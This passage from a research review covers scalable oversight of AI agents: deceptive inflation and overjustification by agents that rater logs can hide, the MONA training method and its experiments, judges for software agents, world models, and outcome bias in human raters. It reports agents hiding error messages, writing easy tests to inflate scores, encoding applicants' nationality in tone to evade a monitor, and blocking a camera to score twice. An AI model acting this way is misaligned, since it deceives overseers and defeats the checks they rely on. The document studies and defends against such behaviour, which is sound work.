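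Their theorem connects both problems to training. It applies when the computer's state fully determines the log. If π\* is truly best but doesn't get the highest ratings, and π_obs gets the highest ratings but isn't truly best, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any policy, the gap between apparent and true value is

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

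Going from π\* to π_obs raises the rating J_obs and lowers the true value J, so J_obs − J increases. That can happen only if E⁺ rises or E⁻ falls. A rise in E⁺ together with a higher rating is called deceptive inflation, and a fall in E⁻ together with a lower true value is called overjustification.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the damage is or how often the two policies differ. In the left half of the table, hiding errors no longer benefits the agent once the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. In simulations of this example, the trained agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion the formula predicted.

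### When the rater sees nothing after the action

A snapshot rater gets no log, so in this model its observation, and therefore its rating, is the same whatever happens after the rated action.

Judging the installation command before it runs can help, because the rater can see the part that discards errors. If the rater understands that part, shares the user's values and expects the installation to succeed with probability q, then trying with errors visible is worth 11 − 15(1 − q) and trying with errors discarded is worth 11 − 16(1 − q). The first value is higher for any q below 1, so this rater ranks the two commands correctly without knowing how often CUDA installs. The rater who reads the log afterward ranks them the wrong way round.

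But the snapshot rater does need q to decide whether the agent should try, because trying openly beats stopping only if q is above one third. Suppose the true success rate is 10% and the rater guesses 50%. The rater then values the attempt at 3.5 when it is worth −2.5. This counts as deceptive inflation under the definition, even though the agent has hidden nothing and the error comes from the rater's own guess.

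At the other extreme, Lang and colleagues consider a rater who knows the agent's exact policy, knows how the world works and reasons perfectly. This rater could give correct feedback without seeing anything the agent did, by calculating the policy's average reward. They rightly call this case unrealistic, but it shows that a rater can in principle make up for missing observations with enough background knowledge.

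### Correcting for what the rater believes

If a developer knew what a rater believed, they could interpret mistaken ratings instead of taking them at face value. Take the robot carrying coffee. Suppose that the rater gives the short path 8.8 when the cup is half full and 4 when it is full, and the developer knows that the rater expects spill rates of 2% and 10%. If a is the value of a safe delivery and b the value of a spill, then

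0.98a + 0.02b = 8.8
0.90a + 0.10b = 4

which gives a = 10 and b = −50. If half-full cups really spill 10% of the time too, the developer can calculate that the short path is worth only 4 and send the robot the long way, against the rater's advice but in line with the rater's values.

This can fail even when the developer knows the rater's beliefs perfectly. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback determines the values of all runs, up to a constant, only if any other change to those values would alter at least one rating. The CUDA example does not meet this condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors, so the ratings determine only an average of the values of the two kinds of run. They are consistent with a user who highly values successful installations with errors discarded, and an agent trained to please that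 hypothetical user would hide errors.

The correction found the right action in three of four simulated cases where ordinary training had picked the wrong one. The paper attributes one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that the feedback would not be enough to determine the right action. When the feedback does determine the values, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the result.

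Writing down a person's beliefs about every possible run of a computer is infeasible. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* replaces them with beliefs about a smaller set of features, such as whether the robot hand has grasped the ball. A developer who knows that people mistook the hand's position for a grasp can treat their approval as approval of grasping.

This works if the features of every real run are a weighted combination of the features that raters believe they see. A rater who thinks that no cup ever spills doesn't meet this condition, and their ratings contain no information about how bad a spill would be, however many snapshots they rate.

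The same work suggests using a large AI model's internal representations as a stand-in for human features, but doesn't test this. More recently, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) treats the problem as a game between an agent and a monitor that sees only part of the evidence.

### Approval without outcomes

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The overseer can correct the agent one action at a time and doesn't have to specify a goal that stays safe when a powerful machine pursues it to the limit. Christiano acknowledged that an approval-directed chess player would make the moves that look good to its overseer, which may not be the moves that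 win.

MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, turns this into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows it. MONA instead chooses the action with the highest

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The sum has the same form as a snapshot rating, with r_A in the place of the rater's guess V̂. Training passes no credit back from later steps, and in this sense the optimization is myopic. The agent can still carry out long plans, provided that the overseer recognises the early steps as useful.

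Training an agent on approval of single actions is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking is when an agent earns high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want. It is multi-step when it takes at least two steps that achieve nothing separately. In a grid game called Camera Dropbox, for example, an agent gets 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The game ends when a camera sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view, it can push in two boxes and score twice.

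Ordinary training credits the second point partly to the moves that blocked the camera. Those moves lose the agent a few hundredths of a point but gain it a whole point, so it learns to make them. Under MONA, each of those moves earns −0.01 plus whatever approval the overseer gives it, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole has no reason to approve. The agent therefore gains nothing by blocking the camera, even if the overseer would never have noticed the trick.

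Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over anything it could set directly to get more reward. An ordinary agent has control incentives over all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has them only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. Because it has one over the approval, a MONA agent still gains by misleading the overseer about the action it is proposing now.

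The proof covers an agent's incentives and doesn't guarantee its behaviour. A MONA agent can still happen to take the first step of a scheme because that step also looks good. A model may also pursue schemes because of goals or habits it acquired elsewhere, an objection Farquhar and colleagues credit to Richard Ngo.

### Three experiments

In each experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on the same rewards. The only difference was whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

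The first task has two steps. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for a solution, then writes the solution. Another copy of the model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they cover. The solution's score depends mostly on how many of the model's own tests it passes. For example, if a problem asks whether a triangle has two equal sides, the model can write ten correct tests that all use triangles with two equal sides, and a program that always answers "true" will pass them all.

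With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests of this sort. Its score rose during training, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model scored lower in training but did better on the separate tests. This held across ten training runs of each method. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They think this affected learning in subtle ways.

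The second task is to review artificial loan applications. The model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it after reading only the rewritten version. A positive cash flow predicts the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time, so a model that secretly passes on the nationality will score higher. A monitor reads the rewritten version and penalises any mention of nationality.

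The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of applications that were identical except for nationality, the summary described a Welsh teacher's finances as sound and an English teacher's as worrying. When Farquhar and colleagues switched only the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and its score was about the best possible without using nationality.

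In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so they were rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, but the results hardly changed. They suspect that the model already avoided such mentions before training. The monitor therefore didn't drive the model to use a code, and the overseer's approval probably had little effect in this task. Cutting off the credit from the loan decision seems to have been enough to prevent the code.

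In the third task, Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize for. The agent put one box in the hole with MONA's single-step horizon, but blocked the camera when the horizon was long enough. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, though, there was a horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

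A further experiment, with two agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues had expected ordinary training to produce lasting collusion between the bidders, but it didn't, so they couldn't test whether MONA would prevent it.

These results are good evidence that the mechanism works in small settings designed to produce the problem. The language tasks had only two steps and used a model far weaker than current ones. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that already did the task properly, so the overseer's foresight was perfect until the researchers added noise.

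### The price of the overseer's foresight

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players until they saw where it led. An overseer scoring each move as it came up would have given it a low score, so Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced it.

An agent trained with MONA can do more than imitate its overseer. If r_A is exactly what an expert would go on to earn after the action, the agent takes the best action at each step as if the expert will take over from there. Such an agent provably does at least as well as the expert. If r_A is exactly what the best possible policy would earn, MONA finds that policy. Real overseers can only estimate these values, and the proofs give no guarantee when the estimates are wrong.

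Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied what happens when software has to learn the approval. Heath first checked the original result against data released by Farquhar and colleagues, which is a weaker test than training the networks again. In that data, an ordinarily trained neural network exploited the camera in 91.5% of games and a MONA network never did.

Heath then fitted two simple classifiers to recorded moves. One estimated the chance that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to the camera trick. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never used the trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with perfect approval.

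An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating isn't reassuring. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought back the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues (2025) meant MONA for agents whose strategies people can no longer follow, and for special cases in which even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable. They didn't recommend it for the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' misbehaviour.

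### If the overseer looks at outcomes after all

An overseer can improve its estimates by trying the action and observing the result, but in the loan task this led the agent to put nationality into the tone of its summaries again. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model read each summary and make the loan decision, then used that decision's score as the approval for the summary. Training still passed no credit back from the agent's own later steps. The agent learned to use tone because the frozen model picked it up and made more decisions that counted as correct.

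Overseers can base their approval on outcomes to varying degrees. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to compute approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. Their main experiments used the second method in the table.

| How the overseer arrives at approval | What limits it or goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent gets no credit for steps the overseer couldn't follow up |
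| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent gets no credit for benefits the overseer can't foresee |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a trick |
| Finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a trick unawares |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can use any trick that works in the simulator |
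| Has the agent finish the task in reality | Training is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

This seems to contradict the shopping study, in which simulated outcomes made the chatbot more honest. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can address flattery and similar faults, which take only one step. But for future superhuman systems, they still think it is safer to keep outcomes out of the reward and fix those faults in other ways.

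The two studies differ in what the outcome measured. In the shop, the simulated outcome checked exactly what a shopper who needs an 8K television wants, so it exposed the lie and corrected a bad forecast. In the loan task, the outcome counted a decision as correct when it matched data that favoured certain nationalities. Information about outcomes therefore gave the agent a more accurate view of a pattern the designers didn't want it to use.

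### The software agent again

Suppose an overseer reads the log so far and approves each of the software agent's commands before it runs. If the agent discards an error message now, the log will look cleaner when the overseer considers the next command, which may then get a better rating. Ordinary training would credit the earlier command for that rating and so teach the agent to hide errors, but MONA would not give it that credit. The same applies when an agent fills the log with needless detail to win the overseer's trust later. MONA can therefore remove both deceptive inflation and overjustification when they depend on what the overseer will see at a later step.

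Now suppose that the overseer rates the whole installation at once from its final log. The installation is then a single step that contains the hidden failure, so MONA changes nothing, and discarding errors again looks worth 4.5 against 3.5. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. In the programming task, they found a trick that fits within one step, so MONA doesn't prevent it. The model can look up the expected answers in its own tests and write a program that returns them. A false claim about a television is also a single step, so MONA wouldn't have stopped the shop assistant from making it.

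MONA also doesn't correct an overseer's honest mistakes. An overseer who thinks CUDA installs successfully half the time, when the real rate is 10%, will keep approving attempts that mostly fail, and withholding outcomes removes the most direct way to discover the mistake. But the overseer can still use facts that don't depend on what the agent does. A success rate measured on similar computers before training began would correct the forecast, and the agent couldn't influence it. A rate that the developer keeps updating from the agent's own logs is less safe, because every error the agent discards would make the installation look more reliable than it is and raise the overseer's approval.

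## Giving the judge of a software agent a prediction of what follows

Researchers can save a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) before an agent's command runs and restore it afterwards. A judge can rate several commands from the same saved state, and the researchers can then run each one to see what it does. They can even show the judge the real results before it chooses, which is better than any prediction.

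### A judge trained with hindsight and used without it

Sun and colleagues built their judge for agents that search the web, work at a command line or write software. The judge sees the history of the run and the agent's proposed next step, including the reasoning behind it, but not what the step will return. It gives the step one of three labels:

- critical, if it fills an important gap, obtains necessary evidence or makes a required change
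- exploratory, if it reduces uncertainty or tests a plausible idea
- noisy, if it repeats earlier work, breaks a constraint, heads in a wrong direction or otherwise promises little progress

An AI annotator produced the training labels. It read complete runs in which an agent had solved its task, including the result of every action, and labelled each step by what that step had contributed. It had to justify each label using only what the agent could have known at the time. Sun and colleagues then trained the judge to produce the justification and the label from only the history and the proposed action. The judge doesn't see what follows the action, but it has learned from many cases how similar actions tend to work out.

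This judge learned from a separate label for each step, unlike the robot verifier whose labels depended on the success of the whole task. The exploratory label also lets the annotator credit a search that was worth making even though it found nothing.

Sun and colleagues tested the judge on 3,000 labelled decisions, a third from each kind of work. Their main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Each F1 score combines the share of steps given a label that deserve it with the share of steps deserving the label that receive it. The judge scored 70.5%, and the best of five general models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 59.9%. The judge did worst on web searches (60.9%) and best on programming (77.8%).

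The benchmark's correct answers also came from AI models that had read finished runs, so part of the lead may come from having learned the annotators' standards. Success on real tasks is a better test. When the judge labels a step noisy, the same model writes new reasoning and a new action, which the agent carries out instead. The table gives average scores over six benchmarks for three agents of increasing size from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. The middle column shows the scores when DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the best of three proposals at every step.

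| Agent | Alone | Best of three proposals | Noisy steps rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 28.5 | 35.1 | 41.8 |
| 9B | 34.5 | 38.9 | 44.1 |
| 35B | 42.2 | 45.4 | 48.8 |

Rewriting random steps helps a little. Sun and colleagues rewrote random steps of the largest agent, as often as the judge would have, and its score rose from 40.9 to 44.1 on a web-search benchmark and from 42.8 to 43.9 on a programming one. When the judge chose the steps, the scores were 48.1 and 48.9. So choosing the right steps accounts for a little over half of the gain in web search and about four-fifths in programming.

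A judge can also be too weak for the agent it supervises. With a stronger agent, Qwen3.5-Plus, the web-search score rose from 44.1 to 52.7, but the command-line and programming scores improved little. Sun and colleagues attribute these small gains to the gap in ability between the agent and their model.

### How sensible steps add up to a mistake

The annotator labelled 60% of the steps in web searches as noisy, even though the runs had succeeded. In the cases Sun and colleagues inspected, the agent had often narrowed its search based on a guess it hadn't checked. They call the general problem task-state contamination, in which an agent treats a guess as a fact, keeps a plan despite new evidence against it, or mistakes partial progress for completion. The mistake stays in the history, which the agent rereads before every later step.

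Suppose an agent must identify a scientist from four clues. It finds someone who fits two of them and notes that this person is the answer. It then looks up the person's students, prizes and employers. Each search is a good way to learn more about that person, so a judge who accepts the note will approve them all. If the guess has a 60% chance of being right, there is a 40% chance that all of these searches are wasted. The judge's errors won't average out over twenty steps, because all twenty depend on the same guess.

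The judge's mistaken belief about the state comes from the agent's own note. The physicians who read a misleading clinic record were in the same position. The next step may follow logically from the note's assumption, so the judge can catch the error only by checking what in the history supports that assumption.

Replacing only the action leaves the false note in place. The 35B agent scored 39.7 on the command-line benchmark when Sun and colleagues let their system edit only actions, 40.8 when it could edit only the reasoning, and 48.3 when it could edit both. In web searches, the full system also led the agent to request 10.1 different pages per question instead of 7.7, and reduced its longest streak of searches without opening a page from 16.9 to 13.2.

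### Imagining each candidate's future

Sun and colleagues deliberately don't predict what a search or command will return. The result depends on changing web pages or the exact state of a machine, and the agent can get the real result by running the step. But some steps are hard to undo, and an agent working on someone's real computer can't try several steps and keep the best.

Other researchers therefore give the judge predictions from a text world model, which describes the next state in words. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these models. Some predict the whole next state, and in small text-based worlds they can predict a single step correctly about 99% of the time. A web page is much longer, and a click usually changes only a small part of it, so models for the web often describe only the change.

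Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, use such predictions to choose actions in desktop programs and on websites:

1. The agent proposes several candidate actions.
2. For each candidate, the world model describes the next screen, the agent's likely next action, the screen after that, and so on for a set number of steps.
3. A judge compares the imagined runs and ranks them.
4. The agent carries out the first action of the best run, then starts again from the real screen.

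The judge ranks the runs against each other because separate scores often fail to distinguish runs that all look plausible. This takes a lot of computation, since looking three steps ahead for three candidates means predicting nine screens for every step the agent actually takes.

Mei and colleagues first checked how well language models predict. Given a real next page and a similar decoy, three models picked the real one 77% to 86% of the time. They were worse at planning a whole task. Only 50% to 65% of their plans agreed with the software's documentation, though this rose to between 85% and 95% when the models could read relevant tutorials.

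The full method therefore gives tutorials to the world model. On 87 desktop tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 38.5% of the time with this method, 31.2% with WebDreamer, an older method that uses predictions without tutorials, and 27.8% with tutorials but no predictions. But in that last setup, the agent also had no judge to compare its candidates. The improvement over it might therefore have come entirely from adding a judge that could read a tutorial, rather than from the imagined screens.

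### Predicted futures, real futures and a tutorial

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, ran the missing comparison between judges that saw nothing of what would follow, judges that saw a text prediction of it, and judges that saw screenshots of what really followed. Their agent proposed three actions at each step, and a judge running on the same AI model picked one. To get the screenshots, they saved the virtual machine, ran each candidate and the agent's next few actions, and then restored the machine. Replayed and live screens rarely differed in any way that mattered, and most of the differences were things like changed advertisements.

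The experiments used 360 everyday desktop tasks from a benchmark called OSWorld. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent completed using the model Qwen3-VL-32B, with a limit of 15 or 50 steps, averaged over three runs. In the tutorial columns, the agent and the judge could both read a tutorial for the task.

| What the judge saw | No tutorial, 15 steps | No tutorial, 50 steps | Tutorial, 15 steps | Tutorial, 50 steps |
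|---|---|---|---|---|
| No future | 43.8 | 47.4 | 51.7 | 57.4 |
| Text prediction, two steps ahead | 44.9 | 49.4 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Real screenshots, two steps ahead | 48.0 | 50.6 | 51.6 | 57.7 |

Showing the judge the next two steps that really happened improved its performance by three or four percentage points when there was no tutorial, but made no measurable difference when there was one. With the tutorial, text predictions seem to have made performance worse, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to predictions of things that wouldn't happen.

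Results were similar with other models and on a harder set of 169 tasks in specialist scientific software, from the ScienceBoard benchmark. All results in the next table are with a tutorial, and the futures again go two steps ahead.

| Model and tasks | No future | Text prediction | Real screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, desktop, 50 steps | 46.8 | 39.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, desktop, 50 steps | 71.0 | 70.2 | 70.1 |
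| Qwen3-VL-32B, scientific | 40.2 | 37.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, scientific | 48.3 | 43.2 | 49.3 |

Giving the judge real screenshots of what follows made no significant difference in any of the results, but there may still be a small benefit. When the screenshots went three steps ahead, agents scored 0.6 to 2.2 points higher than without them in all five comparisons on the scientific tasks and the 50-step desktop tasks. On the desktop tasks with only 15 steps, two of the three models did slightly worse.

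The tutorial made a much bigger difference than any of this. On the scientific tasks, it raised the 32B model's success rate from 18.3% to 40.2% without any prediction of what follows. Most of the benefit came from better proposals. On the desktop tasks with 50 steps, the success rate was 55.4% when only the agent had the tutorial, 47.9% when only the judge had it, and 47.4% when neither did.

Tutorials were also easy to get. For 110 of the desktop tasks, annotators found one online and followed it to check that it worked. For all the others, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the web and wrote one, which nobody checked. Nguyen and colleagues later had Gemini write tutorials for the 110 tasks as well, and found no significant difference in success between the two kinds. But Gemini had seen the instruction and the opening screen, so its tutorials were close to another AI model's plan for the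 exact task. A general manual for the software might help less.

### Why seeing the future added so little

Real screenshots remove errors in predicting an action's effects and the agent's follow-up for the steps they cover, because they show what happened after actions the agent itself chose. The judge still has to estimate how promising the last screen is, which can be hard on a computer. For example, if the task is to export a document, an open export window can look like success even though the file doesn't exist yet.

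Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini classify 2,116 failed runs in which the judge had seen real futures. The most common problem was that the agent and the judge couldn't tell whether the task was finished, so the judge chose to stop too early. The second most common was misjudging progress. The judge often chose an action that had already failed, even when the agent had proposed a better one.

A tutorial lists the steps that lead to the goal, so the judge can check whether a candidate action is the next step without working out how far a screen is from success. It probably also leaves the judge with fewer bad candidates to reject. It gives the judge information about consequences, since it records what worked when somebody else did the task, and it covers the whole task instead of the next two or three steps.

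Seeing only a short way ahead helped little, even without a tutorial. One step of real screenshots raised the 32B model's success by 0.9 points with the 15-step limit and lowered it by 0.6 points with the 50-step limit. The benefit appeared only with two steps. Seeing one step of the real outcome had also misled the judge of the cold mug in the household game.

Real screenshots of what follows an action did sometimes help the agent succeed. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 40 tasks that the agent solved with these screenshots and failed without them. The tutorials for these tasks were partly right but missed some steps. The screenshots helped when an effect was easy to see, such as a new file appearing, or when the agent had too few steps to try the alternatives itself. Some of the scientific tasks allow only five steps.

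*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports a related failure in agents that could choose when to run a simulation. Many rarely ran one, and larger or more capable models did so even less often. When agents did run simulations, they often explored only one possible future, or followed their own confident reasoning over the result.

All the judges in Nguyen's experiments were fairly small models from one family, and none had been trained to interpret screenshots of what follows an action. A stronger or specially trained judge might make better use of the same screenshots. The classification of failures also relies on Gemini's labels, which no human annotators checked.

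### Training the judge instead

*Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a prediction's value depends on which model reads it. The study used 3,000 recorded steps from tasks on Android phones and varied the judge while keeping the agent's candidate actions and a world model's predicted screens fixed. The agent's own first choice matched the recorded action 43.8% of the time. Compared with that baseline, having the same small model judge the predicted screens lowered the match rate by 1.4 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised it by 1.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 by 2.5. When Opus got the same predictions as plain text or as a list of screen elements, its gain fell to about 1.2 points.

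Tang and colleagues then trained a judge that sees no predictions. It learned from recorded steps which candidates matched the action taken, and it raised the match rate to 50.1%. At least one candidate matched in only 56.1% of steps, so no judge could have exceeded that rate.

To measure what predictions add, they trained a second copy of this judge the same way, except that it also saw the predicted screens. They call the difference between the two the decision value of the world model. They compared the judges by AUROC, the chance that a matching candidate scores higher than a non-matching one. The AUROC was 0.775 for the agent's own confidence and about 0.95 for the trained judge. Adding predicted screens changed the judge's AUROC by less than 0.001.

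One likely reason is that the recorded actions already reflect knowledge of consequences. Whoever tapped "scroll" knew what scrolling would do, so a judge trained on thousands of such choices has less need for a picture of the result. Matching the recording is an imperfect target, though, because another action might have worked just as well. The matched comparison also used predicted screens, so it doesn't measure how much real ones would have helped.

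The trained judge also led to more successes on live phone tasks. Three different agents succeeded on 34.5%, 35.3% and 46.6% of tasks with it, compared with 25.3%, 27.6% and 42.2% with an untrained judge that read predicted screens. On 14 Korean-language apps that were new to the trained judge, its AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Untrained judges with predictions scored below 0.7, worse than trusting the agent's confidence.

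On simple web tasks, the result depended on the agent. With a small agent, an untrained judge with predictions scored 38.9%, compared with 32.0% for a trained judge without them. With a large agent, the untrained judge scored 40.8% and the trained judge 44.4%. Tang and colleagues had trained the second judge on recordings from other websites, so it may have learned less about what the buttons did. On tasks about dates, the two agents succeeded 85% and 90% of the time with their own first choices, but never when the judge used predictions.

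### Settings in which predictions helped

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) starts from the idea that a prediction should help a judge tell candidate actions apart. A world model that writes out the whole resulting page can be mostly right and still make the one line that matters hard to find. The paper's world model instead describes what an action will do, and it is rewarded in training when another AI model, using only that description, picks the real resulting page over the page that a different action led to. After training, the descriptions allowed a correct pick 80.8% of the time, compared with 47.8%, about chance, for a model trained on the same data to write out full pages.

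The next table shows how often each judge picked the preferred web action over four alternatives, averaged over four sets of tasks. Both judges are versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Judge | No prediction | Full-page predictions | Predictions trained by matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.8 | 51.5 | 54.7 |
| Trained on preferred actions | 55.8 | 67.6 | 72.7 |

A gain of 17 points for a trained judge looks hard to square with Tang's gain of nothing. The two judges started from very different places, however. When a matching action was among the candidates, Tang's judge picked one 91% of the time, so there was little left for a prediction to fix. The web judge also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and a description of each result may have made up for some of that. Another 7B judge, called WebArbiter, had training in reasoning about web actions and scored 74.6 with no predictions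 at all. (The 55.8 comes from the earlier WebArbiter paper, while the figures with predictions are new, so differences in how the two groups ran their tests could also contribute.)

The predictions also seemed to help on complete tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o finished 13.9% of the tasks in a web benchmark when it proposed one action at a time, 21.8% when it chose among five proposals, and 28.5% when it also saw predictions. The benchmark has 165 tasks, so the last increase is 11 tasks. That is about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent, so it could be chance. GPT-4o had no tutorial here, which is also the condition in which Nguyen's judges benefited from real screenshots.

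The largest benefit comes in much simpler worlds. *Think Once, Act Fast* (Lai, Li and Liu, 2026) uses a small, fast model to choose among listed actions and a large language model to write short programs that support it. Some of these programs are world models, and the small model sees the predicted effect next to each candidate action. In a crafting game, for example, an agent with three units of material A and three of B sees, next to the option of crafting one C, that it will have one A, two B and one C afterwards. In the delivery game, showing human raters the regret of each clip helped them in a similar way.

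In BabyAI, a set of tasks in which an agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms, the small model succeeded 64.0% of the time with all its supporting programs. Without the world models, it succeeded 37.3% of the time, barely more than the 36.0% with none of the programs.

These games have short, fixed rules that a program can reproduce exactly, and when a prediction turns out wrong, the language model can correct the program. A desktop is less predictable, partly because important facts may not be on the screen. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, lists several phone world models that predict from only the current screen and the proposed action. Their input does not include settings on other pages that can change what a button does.

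Lai and colleagues' programs also predict the reward of each action and whether it would complete the task. Nguyen's judges had to infer this from a screenshot and often got it wrong. Nguyen and colleagues note that world models for computer use don't predict rewards, which they think judges need to compare candidates. If they are right, reliably predicting when an action would not finish the task might help judges more than making the predicted screen more realistic.

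### Gains that survive wrong predictions

Some researchers train the agent itself to predict its next observation, hoping this will help it act better. Agents often improve after this training. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked whether the predictions are the reason. They rewarded one copy of a small model for matching the true next observation, a second for matching an observation from a different step, and a third at random.

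The table gives percentages for a set of text-based household tasks, in which the agent chose from a list of possible actions.

| Training reward | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 |
| True next observation | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 |
| Observation from another step | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 |
| Coin flip | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 |

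Training on the wrong observations made the agent much worse at predicting, but it kept most of the improvement. The correct observations accounted for about 3 of the 26 points gained. When the agent had to write its own actions without a list, the copy trained on true observations did worst, succeeding in 9.0% of attempts, while the other two succeeded in 14.5% and 14.3%.

Much of the improvement seems to come from better habits. The untrained model failed to carry out a valid action in 63% of its steps and spent 25% of them stuck in loops. After any of the three kinds of training, it failed in 14% to 20% of steps and hardly ever got stuck in loops. It also considered alternatives more often before acting. In another test, on websites with screenshots, training with random rewards alone raised the share of tasks solved within 64 attempts from 34.8% to 39.8%.

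Che and colleagues studied the agent that acts, so their results can't show whether a judge benefits from reading an accurate prediction. The untrained web judge in the previous section improved without any change to the model, so the gain wasn't a side effect of training. But a paragraph about each candidate action could help a judge just by making it consider every option at more length. Giving the same judge predictions written for other actions would test this.

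## How knowing the outcome can distort a judgment

MONA keeps outcomes away from the overseer because an agent may learn to tamper with them. Even without tampering, outcomes can mislead a rater because they depend partly on luck. A physician may be right every time she recommends an operation with an 8% death rate, yet about one in twelve of those patients will die. Driving home drunk is reckless, but the driver usually arrives safely.

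Psychologists distinguish two errors that a rater can make after learning the result, and a rater can easily make both. Hindsight bias means overestimating how foreseeable the result was. A rater who knows that a patient died thinks death was more likely than they would have said beforehand. Outcome bias means thinking less of the decision because the patient died, even with the same estimate of the risk. In the earlier notation, hindsight bias changes P̂, the rater's model of what actions lead to, while outcome bias changes the rating even if P̂ stays fixed.

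### Surgery, roulette and a mystery deck

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tried to isolate outcome bias by telling people the risks. In the first of five experiments, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

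Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they still gave higher ratings to the decisions that had turned out well.

A student might suspect that a real physician knew more than the story said, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the choice to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. If he took the $200, they also learned what the gamble would have paid. They rated this safe choice 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid $300. Luck can therefore also affect a rating when the rater sees how the rejected option turned out.

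Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the surgery experiment with 692 people online. Each person saw only one ending, whereas the original students saw both and often remembered their earlier answer. People rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. The original effects were 0.53 and 0.21, but the sizes are hard to compare because the design changed. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, used nearly the same surgery story and found a smaller gap in ratings (1.66 against 0.88).

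Unlike the students, most of Aiyer's participants thought that outcomes should count, so a large part of the gap reflects a standard they openly hold. But among the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.21 to 1.08).

### Physicians judging physicians

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 anesthesiologists 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. Each case had a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate care" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

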